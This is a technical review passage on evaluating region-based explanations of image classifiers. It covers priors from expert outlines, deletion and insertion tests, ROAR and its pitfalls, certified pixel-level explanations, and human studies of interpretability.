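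They compared several ways of using outlines of the crosses. GradMask, for example, takes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores and penalises it outside the outline. ActDiff penalises the distance between the embeddings of the full image and a copy whose background pixels have been shuffled, much like the consistency loss in SANM. These methods moved the maps away from the box and improved generalisation, although training with GradMask was unstable. But a network trained only on images with shuffled backgrounds also generalised well, even though its map still highlighted the box.

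On medical images in which disease correlated with the hospital or the viewing angle, training with the experts' outlines again helped when that correlation changed. This time, though, Viviano and colleagues found no strong link between how well a map matched the outlines and how well the classifier generalised. These results support using outlines in training, but they weaken the case for treating a matching map as evidence that the outlines worked.

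A prior can also hide a medically sound dependence on context. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant region in tumour microscopy may include the surrounding tissue. They also left out the "no finding" and "normal" classes of two datasets because these don't correspond to a particular abnormality. In practice, a classifier has to handle such images, and the evidence that a scan is healthy may be spread across all of it.

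### Tests that could settle it

The most direct test of whether a prior works is to hide the organ from the trained classifier. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) did this in *Mask of truth* with ordinary classifiers for chest X-rays and retinal photographs. Classifiers trained on full images performed better when the clinically relevant region was hidden than when only that region was shown. If a prior works, hiding the organ should lower the regularised classifier's performance more than an ordinary classifier's, and hiding the background should lower it less.

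Hiding an area also creates an unfamiliar image, so a second test should replace the background with a real background, as Formby and colleagues did for SANM. Researchers can separate a spurious cue from useful context by testing at hospitals where the suspected cue is no longer associated with the disease. If accuracy collapses there, the cue was spurious. Training with outlines from the wrong patients would show whether a gain comes from the anatomy or just from an extra penalty.

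| Test | S-IB | Locus | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the object or organ | only pixels ranked by a map | no | only pixels ranked by a map |
| Hide the background | no | only in a separately trained classifier | no |
| Replace the background or reverse a misleading cue | no | no | no |
| Train with wrong or random regions | yes, with ResNet-50 on CUB | no | does not apply |

Locus already has an outline for every training image and a segmentation network that can outline the test images, so the first two tests would require no new training.

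## How the methods compare in tests of faithfulness and in use by people

The table compares seven approaches to region explanation. AIM is the example of attention masks inside a network, and S-IB is the example of methods that change only a classifier's training. The computation listed is for explaining one new image, after any training.

| Method | Unit | Selection rule | Sparsity term | Semantic constraint | Classifier retrained? | Cost per image | What the explanation guarantees |
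|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, RISE, LIME | grid square; superpixel in LIME | change in score when units are covered | none | none; whole segments in LIME | no | 50 runs for a 7 × 7 grid, about 1,000 for LIME, 4,000 to 8,000 for RISE | occlusion: the measured effect of covering one square; RISE and LIME: nothing about a single unit |
| IBA | feature-map cell | noise level fitted to the image | information passed on | none, only a blur | no | 100 noisy copies, forwards and backwards | areas at zero bits are together unnecessary for the label |
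| Boolean masks of Zhmoginov and colleagues | pixel | random draw from learned probabilities | information in the masked image | none | yes | one run of selector and classifier | the classifier never receives the hidden colours |
| AIM | feature-map cell | learned 0/1 masks at several stages | target share of cells, on some datasets | none | yes | one run | the prediction uses only the kept cells |
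| P2P | superpixel | learned, with more regions until the classifier is certain | budget for the visible area | whole segments | yes | one run of both networks per budget tried | the classifier never receives the dropped regions |
| SANM | pixel | learned soft mask | distance from a Beta distribution | matching embeddings | yes | one mask and two classifier runs | the blend of image and noise is enough for the masked prediction |
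| S-IB | pixel | sensitivity of the prediction | none on area | none | yes | one forward and one backward pass | none |

Five of the seven methods penalise a mask for keeping too much, but their guarantees differ more. P2P uses units that follow the image, and the pixels it drops never reach the classifier, but it needs a classifier built for the purpose. LIME also uses units that follow the image, and it explains an existing classifier, but it guarantees nothing about the segments it leaves out. IBA offers a guarantee for an existing classifier, but only for feature-map cells. No method in the table combines units that follow the image, an existing classifier and a guarantee about pixels.

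The type of guarantee also affects which test is fair. IBA, P2P and SANM look for a region that is enough for the prediction, and Formby and colleagues warn against reading their masks as a complete account of the decision. If either the front or the wheels of a locomotive are enough for the classifier, a mask that shows only the front scores well on insertion but badly on deletion. A method such as COMET, which is designed to include all the evidence, has the advantage on deletion.

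### Missing evidence or an unfamiliar picture

A classifier's confidence may drop in a deletion test because evidence was removed, or just because a partly blank image is unlike the images it was trained on.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy a classifier can lose because altered images differ from those it was trained on. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on whole photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained a new network of the same type on the altered photographs, it reached 63.53%. Missing information can therefore account for at most 13 of the 76 percentage points lost.

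This effect can make a useless map look faithful. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) computed plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation at the last spatial layer of a ResNet-18. The maps were nearly constant grid patterns that located the right object no better than chance, yet deleting the pixels they marked sharply reduced the model's confidence. Anani and colleagues suspect that the grid-shaped holes themselves disrupted the predictions.

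### Retraining on the damaged images

Hooker and colleagues responded with a test called ROAR, which Zhang and colleagues also ran on InputIBA. For each explanation method, Hooker and colleagues replaced the highest-rated 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour and trained five new networks at each level.

On ImageNet, Birdsnap and Food 101, gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which each combine 15 maps from noisy copies of the image, did far better. Simply averaging the maps did not help, so the gain depends on how a method combines the maps.

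ROAR removes most of the unfamiliarity, but it tests new networks instead of the one that the map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and their artificial example shows why it matters. Only four of its 16 features contain any signal about the label, but all 16 share strong noise. They remove the 12 features without signal first, which should be the worst possible ranking. Accuracy drops quickly without retraining, but with retraining it holds until all 12, or 75% of the features, are gone and the first informative feature is removed.

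Hooker and colleagues conclude that only ROAR detects the bad ranking. But a linear model trained on all 16 features uses the 12 uninformative ones to estimate the common noise and subtract it from the four informative ones, so a faithful explanation of that model should include the 12. The retrained model doesn't need them because it cancels the noise by comparing the four informative features with each other. ROAR therefore measures which features a new model needs, and these can differ from the features the original model used.

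Duplicate evidence causes a further problem. If a map marks only the front of each locomotive, the new network learns to recognise the wheels and accuracy hardly falls. Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy may not fall until all the duplicates are removed, so they test several removal levels. A method that looks for one small, sufficient region still scores poorly at the lower levels.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that label leakage can also make a map look worse than it is, because the positions of the missing pixels give the retrained network extra cues.

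### Why blocks beat scattered pixels

For comparisons of region shape, the most serious objection to ROAR comes from Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, which they presented at a workshop in 2026. They removed part of every picture in the CUB-200 bird dataset in two ways, either as random single pixels or as one random rectangle of the same area. Neither choice contains any information about the classifier. After retraining, accuracy in per cent was:

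| Share removed | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6 | 65.9 |
| 30% | 72.7 | 43.8 |
| 50% | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| 70% | 67.7 | 17.1 |
| 90% | 62.0 | 5.3 |

Lower accuracy is better here, so the rectangle beats the pixels by 43 points at half the area. A network can reconstruct much of a picture from scattered pixels, but not a bird from only the sky beside it.

Song and colleagues then smoothed the maps of several explanation methods. Smoothing uses only the map, so by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, it cannot add information about the classifier. Yet a slight Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and replacing each value with the largest one nearby improved it in 74. ROAD, a variant meant to leak less information through the shape of the mask, was no less affected, with improvements in 78 and 76 comparisons.

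They also prove that a map can gain in ROAR while losing all its information about the classifier. For example, an image might have two independent black-or-white pixels, the first of which determines the label. The explanation marks the first pixel for some classifiers and the second for others. Removing the second pixel leaves the label readable. If the explanation marks the first pixel for every classifier, removing the marked pixel always erases the label, and the ROAR score is perfect.

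Among the unsmoothed maps, total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring values differ, accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. The smoothing experiment shows that smoothness itself raises the score, which the correlation alone could not prove because smoother methods might also be better ones. The experiment also supports Zhang and colleagues' suspicion that Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations beat InputIBA in ROAR because their maps are smoother. Smoothing Grad-CAM's maps gave inconclusive results, which Song and colleagues attribute to the maps already being coarse.

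Any ROAR comparison of superpixels or large squares with single pixels therefore gives the larger units an advantage. A fair test would compare each method with randomly chosen units of the same shape and total area. As a simpler precaution, Song and colleagues recommend reporting the total variation of the maps alongside their scores.

### Training with masks from the start

Vandenhirtz and Vogt argue that their comparison doesn't need ROAR, because P2P and the methods they test for faithfulness all train on masked images. They leave B-cos and the ordinary classifier out of the insertion and deletion tests because neither was trained that way.

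Masked training solves part of the problem. As Hooker and colleagues point out, a replacement colour is uninformative only if the network has learned to treat it that way. P2P's classifier has learned this about black, but not for every pattern of black areas. Insertion adds the most probable regions first, so most of the intermediate pictures resemble images that P2P masks at smaller budgets. Deletion removes those regions first, which leaves combinations that the selector rarely produces. The earliest insertion pictures can also be unfamiliar to the classifier, because P2P's training budgets start at 5% of the image.

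Vandenhirtz and Vogt argue that if unfamiliar pictures explained the results, a method should do well on deletion and badly on insertion. P2P does well on both, and COMET and RB-AEM don't show the predicted pattern either. Unfamiliarity is therefore unlikely to explain the whole ranking. But this comparison doesn't show how much of P2P's steep deletion curve comes from missing evidence, because insertion and deletion produce different pictures.

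The same tests show that faithfulness doesn't require accuracy. DiET classified only 5% of the ImageNet images correctly, but its pixel rankings still matched its own predictions well. A faithful explanation of a poor classifier can help people find out what is wrong with the classifier.

### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

Even tests with the same name differ in what fills the gaps, what they track and which classifier they use:

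| Test | Filling | What the test tracks | Picture before deletion | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vandenhirtz and Vogt | black | share of predictions that stay the same | already masked | ViT-Tiny |
| Formby and colleagues | noise matched to the image | probability of the predicted class | whole | ResNet-18 |
| Anani and colleagues | zeros | confidence in the true class | whole | ResNet-18 |
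| ROAR | average colour | accuracy | whole | ResNet-50, retrained |

These choices can affect scores more than switching methods does. On ImageNet, the same basic method, a sliding window, scored 0.662 on insertion in *RISE*, with a ResNet-50, but 0.572 in the test by Formby and colleagues. That gap of 0.09 is larger than RISE's lead of 0.065 over the sliding window in its own paper.

The insertion curves also end at different values. In the P2P test, the curve must reach 100% once all the kept regions are back, whereas in the SANM test it ends at the average probability for the whole image, which is below 100%. Equally good rankings would therefore produce different areas under the curve in the two tests.

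The share of pixels kept also affects the comparison. Vandenhirtz and Vogt found that, on the same dataset and architecture, P2P with a fixed budget did worse than the adaptive version early in the insertion curve, but better once the share of pixels inserted exceeded that budget. With an adaptive budget, some images need only a few pixels to restore the prediction and others need many.

Papers that share a baseline may still implement it differently. Wall and colleagues list six places in a single transformer block from which Grad-CAM can take its features, including the tokens before they exchange information, the attention weights and the output of the whole block. Most papers don't make their choice fully clear, so a score for "Grad-CAM" on a transformer may refer to any of several maps. For RISE, Anani and colleagues used a 6 × 6 grid and kept each cell visible with probability 0.1,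 whereas the original used a 7 × 7 grid and a probability of 0.5.

### Certified explanations

Certification addresses a different weakness. A change too small for a person to notice can alter an explanation drastically while the prediction stays the same. Anani and colleagues guarantee, pixel by pixel, that small changes will not do this. Their procedure works with any method that produces a heatmap:

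1. Choose a share K and mark the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the image 100 times and compute a new map each time.
3. Certify a pixel as important if, with 99.9% confidence, it is among the top K% in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies. Certify it as unimportant by the same rule.
4. Leave every other pixel undecided.

The guarantee holds for any change to the image whose overall size, the square root of the summed squared changes, is less than

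R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 · 0.674 ≈ 0.10.

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, τ is the 75% threshold, and Φ⁻¹(τ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which 75% of a normal distribution lies. If colour values run from 0 to 1, this allows a change of about 26 brightness levels out of 255 in a single colour value, or less than a tenth of a level per value if the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-pixel image. The guarantee covers slight disturbances, but not a blacked-out square or a new background, and it applies to the result of the noisy votes, not to the original map.

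Certification also requires many runs of the classifier. RISE uses 6,000 masks per map, so mapping 100 copies of one image takes 600,000 runs. Occlusion with a 16-pixel window that moves 8 pixels at a time takes about 73,000. A stricter threshold requires more copies, and 100 were too few to certify anything at 95%.

Anani and colleagues compared 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. At the pixel level, Integrated Gradients and most other gradient-based methods had almost no certified pixels. RISE did best, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. To test localisation, the researchers joined four pictures of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid and measured the share of certified important pixels in the correct quarter. With K at 10%, RISE and LRP placed nearly all of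 these pixels in the correct quarter.

Methods generally had more certified pixels at the final layer, where the maps are coarser. Anani and colleagues see this as a possible advantage of coarse explanations. Enlargement may explain part of the increase, since an enlarged 7 × 7 map gives whole patches of pixels similar values, so their ranks tend to change together. The nearly constant grid patterns from plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation had the highest share of certified pixels although they located nothing, so a certificate of stability is not evidence that a region mattered to the classifier.

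*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* gives a guarantee closer to faithfulness, because it concerns whether the region preserves the prediction. The superpixel version keeps a segment if a large enough share of its pixels exceeds an importance threshold. For each calibration image, it finds the highest threshold at which the kept segments still produce the original prediction. It then uses these thresholds to choose one for new images, based on the error rate the user accepts. The guarantee holds on average over images, so the region may not preserve the prediction for a particular image.

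### Looking right, predicting the model and finding its errors

Studies with people use "interpretability" in at least three senses. The highlighted region can look coherent, such as a cleanly outlined locomotive. It can help a person predict the model's output, for example whether the model would still classify the image as a locomotive with the tracks covered. It can also help a person find an error, such as a tendency to label any empty track a locomotive. A map that highlights the tracks might look wrong and still be the most useful for finding that error.

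Most of the available results concern the first sense, including the ratings and rankings that Knab, Rashid, Baumhauer, Jethani and their colleagues collected. Two of these studies varied region shape directly. In Knab and colleagues' study, participants preferred SAM's segments to conventional ones, and in Rashid and colleagues' study, they preferred colour regions to rectangles. This suggests that people like regions to follow the image. Neither study varied the size of the squares in a grid or measured whether participants understood the classifier better.

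Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, tried four segmentation algorithms on biological images and found that the parts LIME marked as relevant varied strongly with the algorithm. Compact-Watershed agreed best with the areas a person had marked, and Quick-Shift, LIME's usual algorithm, agreed least. Agreement with human marks makes an explanation plausible, but readers should be cautious about all four sets of explanations because they differed so much for the same classifier.

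Other studies give participants a task instead of asking for ratings. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants each completed 20 trials, five for each of four methods, in random order. In each trial, they saw one heatmap and the matching masked image and had to name the object. They saw the whole photograph and its label only afterwards, when they chose the clearest heatmaps.

Participants name the object first so that the label can't influence their answer. But an object is easier to name when more of the image is visible, so the task compares the methods fairly only if they show areas of similar size. In the second task, participants are instructed to avoid overly broad regions, which addresses this problem for their preferences but not for the naming. Correct naming also shows only that a region is enough for a person to recognize the object. A network may need less, or may use dimmed pixels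 that people can't make out. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2023) addresses this difference by comparing how people and a network classify image segments, some produced by people and others by explanation methods.

Testing the second sense requires asking people questions about the model's behaviour. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) divides participants into three groups. One group receives structured attention graphs, which show how different combinations of patches affect the classifier's confidence. The others receive heatmaps from Grad-CAM or from I-GOS, a method that optimises a mask. All participants then predict the classifier's output for combinations of patches they haven't seen.

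This task directly tests whether an explanation helps people with duplicate evidence. A heatmap of the locomotive's front and wheels doesn't show whether the classifier needs both or whether either is enough, while a graph of combinations can. But the experiment varies the form of the explanation and not the shape of its units, so it can't show whether superpixels would help people predict a model's behavior better than squares do.

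*LIMEcraft* (2021) comes closest to the third sense. In its study, 20 participants judged the quality and safety of an image classifier on five images, using ordinary LIME and a version that lets people draw their own superpixels. They then filled in a questionnaire. The differences between the tools were larger for questions about the borders and number of superpixels, and participants who knew LIME better rated its automatic segments lower. Participants valued being able to choose segments more than being able to edit the image.

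These answers show that people want control over the regions, but not that they found more of the model's errors. Testing that would require a classifier with a known fault, such as a reliance on tracks, and a count of how many participants find the fault with squares, with superpixels and with no explanation.
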